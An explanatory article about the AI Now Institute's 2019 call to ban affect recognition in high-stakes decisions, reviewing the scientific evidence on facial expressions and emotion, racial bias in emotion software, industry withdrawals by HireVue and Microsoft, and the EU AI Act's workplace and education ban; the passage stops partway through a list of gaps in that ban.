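# The AI Now 2019 Report and its call to ban affect recognition

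## What is the AI Now 2019 Report, and what did it ask for?

The AI Now Institute at New York University published the *AI Now 2019 Report*, a policy report on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI), on 12 December 2019. Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) described how companies and governments were using AI to watch, rank and manage people, traced the campaigns that people organized in response, and made twelve recommendations. The first was that regulators should ban the use of affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives.

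Affect recognition is software whose makers claim it can detect emotions or other inner states from the face, voice, gait or other bodily signals. An employer might run it on recorded job interviews to score how enthusiastic each candidate is. Facial recognition identifies a person, or confirms their identity, from an image of the face, as when police compare a still from a security camera with a database of mugshots. The institute classed affect recognition as a kind of facial recognition, and its short definitions mention only faces, although the full report also discusses tone of voice and gait. Crawford and colleagues made different recommendations for the two technologies.

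### The institute and its yearly reports

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now in 2017. It launched on 15 November with support from six NYU schools and a partnership with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), according to *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, a notice from NYU's Tandon engineering school. Both founders also worked in the industry they meant to study, Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as the leader of a research group at Google.

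Whittaker left Google in 2019. She and her colleagues there had been organizing against harmful uses of AI and workplace abuses, as the founders recounted that October in a talk published as the AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019). So one of the people who credited workers with restraining the industry had been one of those workers, which matters when weighing the claim.

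The yearly reports are slightly older than the institute. The first dates from 2016, and in *AI Now 2017 Report*, Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues (2017) wrote that the institute's official launch was still to come. The AI Now Institute counted the 2018 edition as the third in a mailing-list announcement, *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018), which makes the 2019 report the fourth. The 2019 report has sixteen authors, including Crawford and Whittaker. Two of their co-authors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, now run the institute, which has operated independently since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors.

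### What the ban would have covered

Recommendation 1 is that regulators should ban affect recognition in "important decisions that impact people's lives and access to opportunities", and that AI companies should stop deploying it until then. Crawford and colleagues gave four examples: whom an employer interviews or hires, what an insurer charges, how a clinic assesses a patient's pain, and how a school judges a student's performance. They wanted the technology to play no role in such decisions, not even as a score that a recruiter considers before making up their own mind.

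The ban would cover certain uses and leave the technology itself legal. A laboratory could still study facial movements, and a games company could sell a toy that reacts to a smile. Some products would be hard to classify. By 2018, Affectiva, which sells emotion measurement, was promising to make driving safer by monitoring the emotions of people in the car. Sounding an alarm when a driver looks angry probably wouldn't count as deciding anyone's access to opportunities, but using the same readings to set insurance premiums plainly would.

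The report asks companies to "stop deploying" affect recognition, with no exception for toys or alarms. Taken literally, this voluntary halt would cover more uses than the legal ban that was to replace it. Crawford and colleagues may have meant the same uses in both parts of the recommendation.

A year earlier, the institute had asked for less. In *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) put facial and affect recognition together in one recommendation and called for "stringent regulation" of both. They wanted national laws requiring strong oversight, clear limits and public transparency. They also wanted communities to have the right to reject either technology in both public and private settings. Telling people that the technology was in use would not be enough, and the threshold for consent would have to be high.

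However, Whittaker and colleagues already called affect recognition "debunked pseudoscience" and likened it to phrenology and physiognomy, the old practices of reading character from the skull and the face. That judgment was hard to reconcile with a request for oversight and transparency. If software cannot tell what a job candidate feels, an audit may expose the failure, but publishing the rules for its use will not make its scores meaningful. The 2019 recommendation resolved this inconsistency. It also had newer support, because the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues had published a long review of the research on facial expressions in the meantime.

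The AI Now 2019 Report recommends a different remedy for facial recognition, a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. Under Recommendation 2, government and business would halt all use of it in sensitive social and political settings, including surveillance, policing, education and employment, until researchers have fully studied the risks and adequate regulations are in place. Crawford and colleagues also wanted lawmakers to add transparency requirements and give the communities on whom the technology is used the power to evaluate and refuse it.

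The report's demands differ because its complaints about the two technologies differ. The complaint against affect recognition is that it does not do what its sellers claim. Facial recognition often does work, but better accuracy would not have satisfied the institute. Crawford had written that such systems are "dangerous when they fail, and harmful when they work". She argued that the poor and people of color already face more surveillance and more arrests, so even a system that never misidentified anyone would harm them most. Rules about who may use facial recognition, and on whom, could in principle address that. But the moratorium has no test for when its conditions have been met. Nobody in particular is responsible for deciding that the risks are "fully studied" or the regulations "adequate", so the halt could end within a year or never.

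Facial recognition was far more widespread, but the AI Now Institute made affect recognition its top priority for two reasons. The science did not justify using affect recognition, and there was still time to stop it from spreading widely. The second reason is tactical, because it is easier to keep a product out of hiring and schools than to remove it once employers and head teachers depend on it.

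### The other ten recommendations

The remaining recommendations cover a lot of ground:

- On surveillance, states should pass broader biometric privacy laws that bind government as well as business, building on a 2008 Illinois law that requires consent before a company collects biometric data. Lawmakers should also regulate the merging of public and private surveillance. Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras were the obvious case, since the company had by then made partnerships with over 400 police departments.
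- On work, employees should have the right to contest exploitative or invasive AI, with unions' help, and technology workers should have the right to know what they are building and to object to harmful uses of it.
- On the industry and its research, companies should make structural changes to deal with racism, misogyny and lack of diversity. Research on bias should look beyond technical fixes, and machine learning researchers should consider possible harms and document where their models and data come from.
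- On climate, governments should make the AI industry disclose its impact. Algorithmic impact assessments, which are reviews of a system's likely effects, should take in climate, health and the displacement of people from where they live.
- On health, the law should require informed consent before anyone uses personal data in health-related AI.

Some of these requests are stronger versions of old ones. In 2018, Whittaker and colleagues asked technology companies to protect conscientious objectors and whistleblowers; the 2019 report demanded this as a right. The 2018 list also urged companies to set up external ethics advisory boards and give ordinary employees seats on the board of directors. The 2019 list drops this request, and Google's experience in spring 2019 may help to explain why.

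### Pressure and ethics principles

Crawford and colleagues based their recommendations on the argument that AI was widening existing inequalities by shifting information and control from people who had little to people who already had plenty.

One of the AI Now Institute's examples came from Michigan. To cut costs, the state installed software called MiDAS to flag workers suspected of benefits fraud, and dismissed its entire fraud detection division. According to the institute, the software was wrong 93% of the time and falsely accused more than 40,000 residents, many of whom went bankrupt. Jennifer Lord, the attorney who sued on their behalf, had to take the case to the state's supreme court. Better software would have spared many of these people, but the institute's founders also blamed the wider austerity policy that MiDAS was part of.

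If AI does harm in this way, the people who profit from it are unlikely to restrain it unprompted. Many technology companies had published ethics principles by then, but Whittaker and colleagues had argued in 2018 that such principles are rarely enforced and have little measurable effect on how engineers build software unless they are tied to accountability. According to Digital Watch's *AI Now Institute publishes 2019 report*, the 2019 report said that community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, rather than corporate ethics statements, were "primarily responsible for pressuring tech companies and governments to set guardrails".

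This causal claim is difficult to establish. Crawford and colleagues supported it mostly with cases, two of which show their reasoning well.

The first concerns Google, which on 26 March 2019 announced a council of eight outside members to advise it on questions such as facial recognition. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) presented the council as a complement to the AI principles the company had published the previous June. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April, Fortune (2019) reported, a group of employees published an open letter demanding her removal over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views. They wrote that choosing James showed that Google's idea of ethics "values proximity to power over the wellbeing of trans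 people". The copy published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 signers from Google; Crawford and colleagues put the total at over 2,500, presumably from a later count. On 4 April Google added a note to its announcement saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it.

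The council had lasted nine days. This is strong evidence that a company's ethics body is a weak restraint on the company, because Google chose the members and closed the council with a paragraph on a blog. It is weaker evidence that workers restrain AI. The petition did not stop or alter any AI product, and it was not clearly the only cause of the closure. Two of the members had drawn controversy, according to a Vox report relayed in FashionNetwork's *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council*, and Google gave no reason more specific than the environment. The closure is also awkward for the institute, which had recommended more or less this kind of outside advisory board four months before.

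The other case, Atlantic Plaza Towers, is a better fit. It is a complex of about 700 rent-stabilized apartments in Brownsville, Brooklyn. In July 2018 its landlord, Robert Nelson, applied to the state housing agency for permission to install a facial recognition entry system called StoneLock. He did not tell the tenants, who learned of it that autumn in a letter from the agency. On 1 May 2019 their lawyers filed a formal opposition, which combined the objections of 134 residents, according to CityLab (2019). The landlord had made clear that nobody could opt out.

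Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord’s Application* (2019) sets out the tenants' grounds. The buildings already had a guard, key fobs and 24-hour cameras, and Nelson had not identified any security problem that would justify more. Studies had found such systems less accurate for people of color and women, who made up about 90% and 80% of the tenants, and an error could lock people out of their own homes. The lawyers also made arguments that did not depend on the scanner's accuracy. Rent-stabilization law entitles tenants to renew a lease on the same terms, and a requirement to hand over biometric data would be a new term. In earlier decisions on key fobs, the agency had said that the associated databases must not hold tenants' confidential information. Several tenants also suspected that the system had little to do with safety. "We believe he's doing this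 to attract new tenants who don't look like us," said Icemae Downes, a longtime resident.

Nelson gave up the plan in November 2019 and told the tenants in person, at a town hall where nobody had expected him. The Real Deal's *Brooklyn landlord nixes plans to use facial recognition software* (2019) reported the decision three weeks before the institute's report came out.

Here organized tenants stopped an AI system, and no ethics statement played any part. Because the apartments were rent-stabilized, Nelson needed the state's approval, which gave the tenants advance warning, an agency to complain to and many months to find lawyers and allies. Tenants of an ordinary private building might have found the scanner already on the door. The case therefore supports the idea that pressure works, though here it worked through an existing regulation. The institute sent the agency a letter supporting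 the tenants, and Rashida Richardson, who co-wrote the report, spoke publicly on their side.

Campaigners were also getting laws passed. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition, after a campaign led by groups such as Media Justice. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, passed similar bans within months. In Lockport, New York, protests by students and parents led the school district to pause a facial recognition system. The Brooklyn tenants' work contributed to a public housing bill in Congress, the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act.

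Crawford and colleagues did not think this was nearly enough. According to Digital Watch's summary of their view, governments were adopting AI for surveillance and control faster than efforts to regulate it could keep up. The city bans also applied only to municipal departments, including the police, so private employers and insurers could keep using affect recognition.

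## Does the evidence support banning affect recognition?

The AI Now Institute argues, roughly, that regulators should keep affect recognition software out of decisions in hiring, insurance, medicine and schooling, where an error can do someone real damage. The software measures facial movements, such as a lowered brow, and infers feelings from them. The institute argues that these movements do not reveal feelings dependably, so many of the inferences are wrong, and that the errors affect some people more than others.

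Most of the weight rests on the claim about faces. Psychologists had been arguing about it for decades.

### From a scowl to a feeling

Much commercial affect recognition assumes some form of the basic emotion view, the theory that a few emotions (usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise) each have a typical facial expression shared across cultures. *From seeing to showing* (Lee, Hwang and Kim, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Paul Ekman developed the theory from cross-cultural research. According to *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021), the theory requires people to scowl often enough when angry, though not always, and rarely enough otherwise, that an observer can infer anger from a scowl with high confidence.

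*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) tested that idea against the published research, five months before the institute's report came out. Its five authors, from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They said they were judging the simpler version of Ekman's theory that companies and the public had taken from it, not the theory itself. Microsoft, for instance, then described the emotions its software detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

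A system of this kind has to identify a movement and then interpret it. Identifying movements is easier. Researchers use a coding schem that gives each visible movement a number (a lowered brow is 4, raised lip corners are 12), and by 2019 the best software agreed with trained human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing pictures. On everyday pictures, accuracy in a 2017 contest was below 83%. Better cameras and models can close that gap, but they don't improve the interpretation. An experimenter who makes people angry and counts the scowls learns how likely angry people are to scowl, but an employer needs to know how likely a scowling person is to be angry, and the two probabilities can be very different.

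Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial movement must meet before anyone can treat it as a sign of an emotion:

- Reliability: people who feel the emotion make the movement often.
- Specificity: people who don't feel it make the movement rarely.
- Generalizability: both patterns hold across studies, settings and populations, including small and remote societies.
- Validity: other evidence, preferably something more objective than anyone's opinion, confirms that the person really is in that emotional state.

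"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" counts reliability and specificity rates of 20–39% as weak support, 40–69% as moderate and 70–90% as strong. It adapts these cutoffs from earlier work, some of it by researchers sympathetic to the basic emotion view, so they were not simply chosen to make that view fail.

The evidence that people reliably make the predicted facial expression when they feel an emotion is weak. A meta-analysis pooled the results of 76 studies, with 4,487 people in total, and found that people in an emotional episode made the predicted expression 22% of the time on average. The figure for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. Results outside the laboratory were similar. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 produced the smile that wrinkles the eyes and supposedly shows genuine happiness, and all 8 were interacting with somebody at the time.

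Most studies never recorded how often people made the expression without the emotion, so there was little evidence on specificity. The findings also generalized poorly. Results supported the basic emotion view most when participants matched posed faces to a short list of emotion words, and much less when they could answer freely. Trobriand Islanders, in the South Pacific, consistently read the wide-eyed gasp as a threat, while Americans read it as fear.

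Validity is the hardest criterion, since no measurement of the body or brain reliably identifies an emotion. Researchers mostly have to ask people how they feel, and people can be mistaken or lack the words. For the same reason, critics of the software often cannot prove that a particular score was wrong. But sellers claim to know what a stranger feels, so they ought to supply the proof.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that it was "premature" to use the technology to decide what people feel. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and facial movements also carry plenty of other social information, so the researchers did not call them meaningless. The AI Now Institute went further, stating that affect recognition has no sound scientific basis. The weak association between expressions and emotions provides some basis, though a poor one for rejecting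 a job applicant.

### A thousand moments at work

Some arithmetic shows how poorly a scowl indicates anger. Suppose that software watches an employee during 1,000 moments, and that the employee is angry in 100 of them. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that people scowl roughly 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Nobody has a good figure for how often people scowl when they aren't angry, so this example assumes 10%.

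| | Angry | Not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowling | 25 | 90 | 115 |
| Not scowling | 75 | 810 | 885 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 25 of the 115 scowls signal anger, and the software misses 75 angry moments. A scowl raises the chance of anger from 10% to about 22%, but a manager who acted on every scowl would be wrong almost four times in five. A program that always answered "not angry" would be right 900 times out of 1,000, while the software that relies on scowls would be right 835 times.

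The result depends heavily on the assumption that people scowl 10% of the time when they aren't angry. If the rate were 2%, 58% of scowls would signal anger; at 20%, only 12% would. This rate is therefore one of the first figures a buyer should ask for, though researchers have mostly failed to collect it.

### The argument over the size of the effect

The 22% average for reliability came from an early version of work by two psychologists in Madrid, Durán and Fernández-Dols. The later version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), found an average co-occurrence of .13 between an emotion and the full predicted expression. Including partial expressions raised the average to .23. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was .30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Durán and Fernández-Dols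 concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal".

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, looked at the same numbers and drew the opposite conclusion. They pointed out that the association was up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and that it exceeded 76% of the pooled effects reported in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social behavior. They also objected to some of Durán and Fernández-Dols's choices. For example, the main analysis of happiness excluded studies of "amusement" and studies that compared the same person at different times. They argued that including these studies would have made the association even stronger. Durán and Fernández-Dols published a reply, but the two sides still disagreed.

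The dispute is partly about what "reliably" means. For a researcher testing whether feelings and facial expressions are connected at all, a correlation of .30 is respectable by the field's standards, but someone choosing between two job candidates needs a much stronger one. If the correlation of .30 held between people, and both measures followed a bell curve, picking the candidate with the stronger expression as the one with the stronger feeling would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An average over thousands of people can be real and still be a poor guide to any one of them, because the other things that move a face, such as habit, manners, tiredness and who is watching, cancel out only in the average.

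Witkower and colleagues may be right that a fuller set of studies would give a higher figure, but it would have to be much higher to make the software reliable. Even at a correlation of .50, the same comparison between candidates would be wrong one time in three.

Le Mau and colleagues, a team that included Barrett, analyzed 604 photographs of professional actors performing detailed scenarios, such as a biker whose motorcycle has just been hit by a Porsche. Only fear, happiness and surprise reached even moderate reliability and specificity, although actors might be expected to give the clearest signals. Acting an emotion is different from feeling it, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that people make the expressions shown in textbooks less often than textbooks imply. In September 2026 Lee and colleagues still described the idea that faces reliably mirror emotions as "highly contested",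 and noted that little research examines the faces people make while feeling something, compared with the large literature on how people read photographs.

### Who bears the errors

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) gives reason to think that affect recognition's mistakes are spread unevenly across racial groups, which would make it unfair as well as inaccurate. Rhue ran 400 official portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The portraits make a fairly clean comparison because the players are men of similar age and build, dressed alike and facing the camera.

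In *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, published in The Conversation, Rhue reported that Face++ scored Black basketball players as twice as angry as white players on average, and that Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. Differences in smiling did not explain this. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, nearly identical smile scores (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100), but rated Collison 27% angry and Hayward 0.13%. Face++ rated Black players as angrier at every level of smiling, whereas Microsoft's gap appeared mainly when the expression was ambiguous and closed as the smile widened. A Black job candidate assessed by a system like Microsoft's could protect himself by smiling throughout the interview, but a white candidate would not need to.

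Nobody asked the players how they felt, so the study can't be used to tell which scores were right. It does show that two faces with the same smile could get different emotion scores, and that the differences correlated with race. The study included no women and tested only two products, both now long out of date. It is enough to establish that the institute's worry was well founded in 2019, but it doesn't estimate how large the gap would be in a system that an employer might buy today.

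### Have newer models solved the problem?

Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, have become very good at a related task. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) gave eleven of these models 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. In an earlier benchmark, such models had done about as well as random guessing. Hallmen and colleagues suspected that the benchmark's prompts were part of the problem, since one required exactly 25 emotions for every face. They instead asked one yes/no question per emotion and scored the probability that the model assigned to "yes".

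On the five emotions the experts agreed on most, agreement between two experts was 0.468, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The eleven models' agreement with an expert averaged 0.553, and every model agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. So software can now read a facial expression about as well as a trained person would. But image generators made all the portraits, so there were no real feelings to identify. As Hallmen and colleagues say, the ratings record how observers perceive an expression, and even the observers' agreement was only 0.202 across all 40 emotions.

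Some product tests also use posed expressions in place of felt emotion. To validate a face-reading tool for health care, Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026), in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, had participants make positive, negative and neutral expressions. A tool could pass that test by recognizing posed expressions and could still miss the pain of a patient who keeps a straight face.

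Testing whether software can detect felt emotion means comparing its output with people's reports of their own feelings. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, did this for voice and text. They trained models on observers' ratings of podcast clips, then tested them on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own state immediately afterwards. An audio model scored .48 against observers' ratings of how calm or excited the speakers were, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Against the speakers' own ratings it scored .03, which is almost no agreement. Most of the models did better at predicting whether speakers felt good or bad, scoring around .3.

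The one impressive exception was a language model reading the transcript, which reached .8 on good versus bad feeling when the speaker was talking about something of great personal importance. The same model had decided which passages were important, and the researchers checked a tenth of its decisions for obvious errors, so the result needs repeating with independent judges. It also came from the speaker's words. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) found something similar using lists of emotional words, a far cruder tool. In 193 recordings of people describing good and bad events in their lives, scores based on these lists correlated with the speakers' own ratings at .51 to .64. In written accounts of rejecting somebody, the correlations were at most .20. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports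 that language models still struggle to name the particular emotions people disclose in their own writing.

Models can also predict people's feelings from what causes them. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), models predicted how pictures made viewers feel, with correlations as high as .96 for fear and .94 for joy. In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), Gemini's estimates for video clips correlated with viewers' ratings at .553 on average. The models were not given the viewers' faces. If anything, these results support Barrett and colleagues' view that much of the information about emotion comes from context. They offer little to an employer, who wants to know how candidates differ when all of them get the same interview.

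The institute's claim about faces still holds up fairly well after seven years. Models have become much better at matching human observers' judgments, but there is still little evidence that they can detect what a person feels from their face.

### Two gaps in the case for a ban

The institute wanted to ban affect recognition in general, including systems that use the voice, gait or other bodily signals, and research on faces cannot settle whether those work. The evidence on physiological signals is no more favorable. Barrett and colleagues cite pooled results from hundreds of experiments that found no dependable bodily pattern for any emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. The monologue study offers modest support for inferring from the voice whether a speaker feels good or bad, but not for inferring excitement. None of this evidence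 concerns gait. A regulator could still ban gait systems by requiring sellers to prove that they work, as regulators do with medicines, but should then state that the ban on these systems rests on an absence of evidence.

The other gap is more serious. If the only objection to affect recognition is that it doesn't work, that supports a moratorium until it does, not a ban. Yet the institute reserved its moratorium for facial recognition, which it considered harmful even when accurate. On those grounds alone, a ban seems better suited to facial recognition and a moratorium to affect recognition.

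A defender of the software could add that human interviewers also read faces, on the same weak evidence and with their own prejudices, and would keep doing so after a ban. This is a fair point, and the results on matching experts strengthen it. However, a candidate whom one interviewer misreads may do better with the next, while a single product can repeat the same misreading at every company that buys it. A manager may also trust a score more than a colleague's hunch because it looks like a measurement.

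The institute's best reply is that accurate systems could also do harm. An employer could find out which workers resented a pay cut but hid it. People learn early to keep some feelings to themselves. In experiments by the psychologist Pamela Cole, preschool children who unwrapped a disappointing gift, such as a broken pair of sunglasses, smiled and thanked the adult who gave it to them. An accurate reading might also be irrelevant, since a candidate who is terrified in an interview may be very good at the job. The case for a permanent ban needs these arguments about privacy, power and fairness, but no study of facial muscles can establish them.

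A system accurate enough to answer the scientific objection might strengthen the moral one. Barrett and colleagues doubted that any algorithm could read feelings from the face alone, but they thought that many measurements together might succeed, especially if researchers studied each person in depth. These included posture, gait, tone of voice, heart activity, eye movements, brain activity and who the person was with, recorded across many situations and times of day. An employer who wanted that accuracy might have to collect all of this from every applicant.

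## How was the call for a ban received, and how much of it has been adopted?

The call to ban affect recognition got wide press coverage, and several of the companies the AI Now Institute had named defended their products. Over the next few years, HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, and Microsoft withdrew features of the kind the institute had criticized. The European Union then banned affect recognition in workplaces and education, which covers two of the institute's four examples, hiring and schools, but not insurance or pain assessment. There is much less evidence that the report caused any of these changes than that they happened.

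### Headlines and replies

Reuters and the BBC ran stories on the day the report came out, according to the AI Now Institute's list of its press coverage. Several headlines made the demand sound broader than it was. In MIT Technology Review, Jee (2019) correctly wrote that the institute wanted the technology "banned from use in decisions that affect people's lives", but the headline, which Futurism reproduced in a link, was "Emotion recognition technology should be banned". The BBC's headline, *Emotion-detecting tech should be restricted by law*, was more careful, but the technology site Slashdot reposted the BBC's text as *Emotion Recognition Tech Should Be Banned, Says an AI Research Institute*. The Inquirer's *Researchers call for harnessing, regulation of AI* also overstated the demand, in the article itself, just before quoting the narrower wording.

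The institute was partly responsible for the confusion, since its interim request to companies had no exceptions.

Oxygen Forensics, which sold emotion detection to the police, was among the companies that replied. Its chief operating officer, Lee Reiber, told the BBC that detecting anger, stress or anxiety gives investigators "additional insight". Kim Paone, a HireVue spokeswoman, told Reuters that the company's technology had helped to remove "very significant human bias" from hiring. In their quoted remarks, neither offered evidence that the software could detect what anyone felt. Amazon maintained that its software describes only how a face looks. This largely concedes the institute's scientific point and leaves customers to decide what the look means.

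Joshua Feast, the chief executive of Cogito, conceded that the industry needed "more proof" that machines can detect emotion before machines make automated decisions based on it. Cogito's software analyzes voices to help call-center staff notice when a customer is becoming distressed, and Feast thought it was already reasonable to give people this kind of help. The AI Now Institute would have rejected his compromise in hiring or insurance, where it opposed even advisory scores.

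Charles Nduka, the founder of Emteq, was working on emotion detection for virtual-reality headsets, and the institute had not criticized his firm. He agreed that the software lacks context, since a person may be frowning because the sun is in their eyes. He also supported regulation, but feared that lawmakers would obstruct medical work and "throw out the baby with the bathwater". His objection is stronger against the headlines than against the recommendation, though the institute did want to keep the technology out of pain assessment.

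### Researchers' reactions

Chen and Hao reported in *Emotion AI researchers say overblown claims give their work a bad name* that the hype around products such as HireVue's also worried researchers in affective computing, the academic field that builds these systems. Chen and Hao argued that the lack of regulation was bad for the field as well as for consumers. Whittaker, speaking for AI Now, stressed the difference between research and commercialization, MIT Technology Review reported.

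Even Paul Ekman, whose theory many of the products rely on, wanted tighter rules. He had worked on the technology with Apple and Emotient. In Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, he called it a threat to privacy, an objection that would apply even if the software worked perfectly. He said the law should require companies to get consent from each person they scan. But consent offers little protection in a job interview, where a candidate who refuses may lose the chance of the job.

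The roboticist Ayanna Howard, who builds robots that teach social behavior to children with autism, defended some uses. Her robots run a modified version of Microsoft's expression software, and if a child looks angry, they change their movements to calm things down. Howard said the software only has to be right "more than random", which seems a sensible standard for a robot that can try again a moment later. Barrett thought the software was more accurate for large crowds than for individuals. Both points support restricting particular uses rather than banning the technology.

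The article also describes an employer that was pleased with such software, the Copenhagen technology company Airtame. Candidates recorded 60-second answers, which software from the Munich company Retorio turned into personality profiles and a ranked list. Mark Gray, then an Airtame executive, wanted a less arbitrary basis for hiring than whether a recruiter liked a candidate. He produced a chart in which the performance of several recent sales hires tracked their personality scores. Several hires are far too few to validate a hiring test, and nobody could know how the rejected candidates would have performed.

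Crawford's position had shifted slightly by August 2021. In an essay for TIME, she asked for "stronger scientific safeguards" and compared AI with medicines and vaccines, which companies must test thoroughly before selling them. The comparison suggests an approval system under which products that passed their tests could be sold, an option the 2019 recommendation did not include.

### HireVue and Microsoft

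Five weeks before the report appeared, on 6 November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American nonprofit, filed a complaint against HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. EPIC (2019) accused the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of assessing applicants' appearance with an opaque algorithm. In a passage quoted by Bloomberg Law, EPIC said that the algorithms were secret "even to HireVue itself, in some cases", and that candidates therefore could not know what they were consenting to.

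On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all its new assessments early in 2020. *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*, published by SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, dates the change to March 2020. So HireVue dropped the feature about three months after the report but didn't announce it for most of a year. Because the announcement refers only to new assessments, it is unclear how long customers kept using older ones that scored faces.

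HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because software had become better at analyzing language, so the face no longer added much. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, said in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, acknowledged in WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that public outcry also influenced the decision. He said the feature added some value but "wasn't worth the concern".

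Both explanations are probably true, which makes HireVue a modest example of successful pressure. HireVue gave up very little accuracy by dropping facial analysis, which contributed a quarter of one percent. It may have given up more in marketing, since EPIC's lawyer John Davisson described facial analysis as a "keystone feature" of what HireVue had been selling.

HireVue kept analyzing how candidates speak. EPIC (2021) objected that the company would continue to use speech, intonation and behavior, with similar risks to privacy and fairness. Parker told SHRM that the software mainly assessed a transcript of the answers, while Zuloaga said that pauses and tone were small factors that the company was checking for bias. An outside audit that HireVue published with its announcement found that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But the auditors examined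 only one representative use, and they recommended that HireVue look into how it scored people with different accents.

Microsoft's withdrawal went further in some ways, because the company accepted much of the scientific criticism. In 2019 it still described the emotions its software detected as universal. Its later *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* said that there was no agreed definition of "emotions" and that the link between expression and feeling could not be generalized across uses, regions and demographic groups. Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference in its Face service to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023. It also withdrew the detection of gender, age, smiles, hair and makeup.

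Microsoft kept these capabilities for its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the company had withdrawn only open-ended access for outside developers. That is a real limit on the withdrawal, but the institute's proposed legal ban would also have allowed harmless uses.

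Neither withdrawal ended the trade. In 2026 Yoshihara and colleagues were still validating Kokoro Sensor, a face-reading tool, for use in health care.

### The European ban

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turned part of the institute's request into law. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits companies from selling AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, and anyone from using them there, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days later, explain how the Commission interprets it. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the ban means.

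The Commission reads "workplace" broadly. The ban protects job candidates, contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees, and it applies in shops, vehicles and virtual offices. A supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its cashiers are happy. In education, the ban covers admissions as well as teaching. A university may not use software to infer whether students are interested in a lecture, but it may track their eye movements during an online exam to catch cheating, provided the system doesn't also infer anxiety. A school can't require its pupils to use a language-learning app that reads their emotions, though someone learning at home can use the same app.

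Whether emotion detection is legal depends on people's roles as much as on the place. A call center may legally use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees', even though both are on the same call. Cogito's product, as the BBC described it in 2019, would be legal under that rule.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Medical use means treatment with a device that carries the CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements. An employer cannot use the medical exception to monitor general stress, or even to detect burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. Howard's robots could probably work with autistic children in a clinic without needing an exception, but in a school they would have to be certified medical devices.

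The Commission has also allowed call centers to use emotion recognition to train staff, if the results never reach human resources and can't affect anyone's promotion. The article itself does not mention this exception. Compliance will be hard to check from outside, and a court might not accept the exception.

There are other ways around the ban:

- **Text:** The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behavior, such as facial expressions, voice, gait or typing rhythm. The Commission says that inferring emotion from written text is outside it. By the same reasoning, an employer could probably transcribe an interview and ask a language model what the candidate was feeling.
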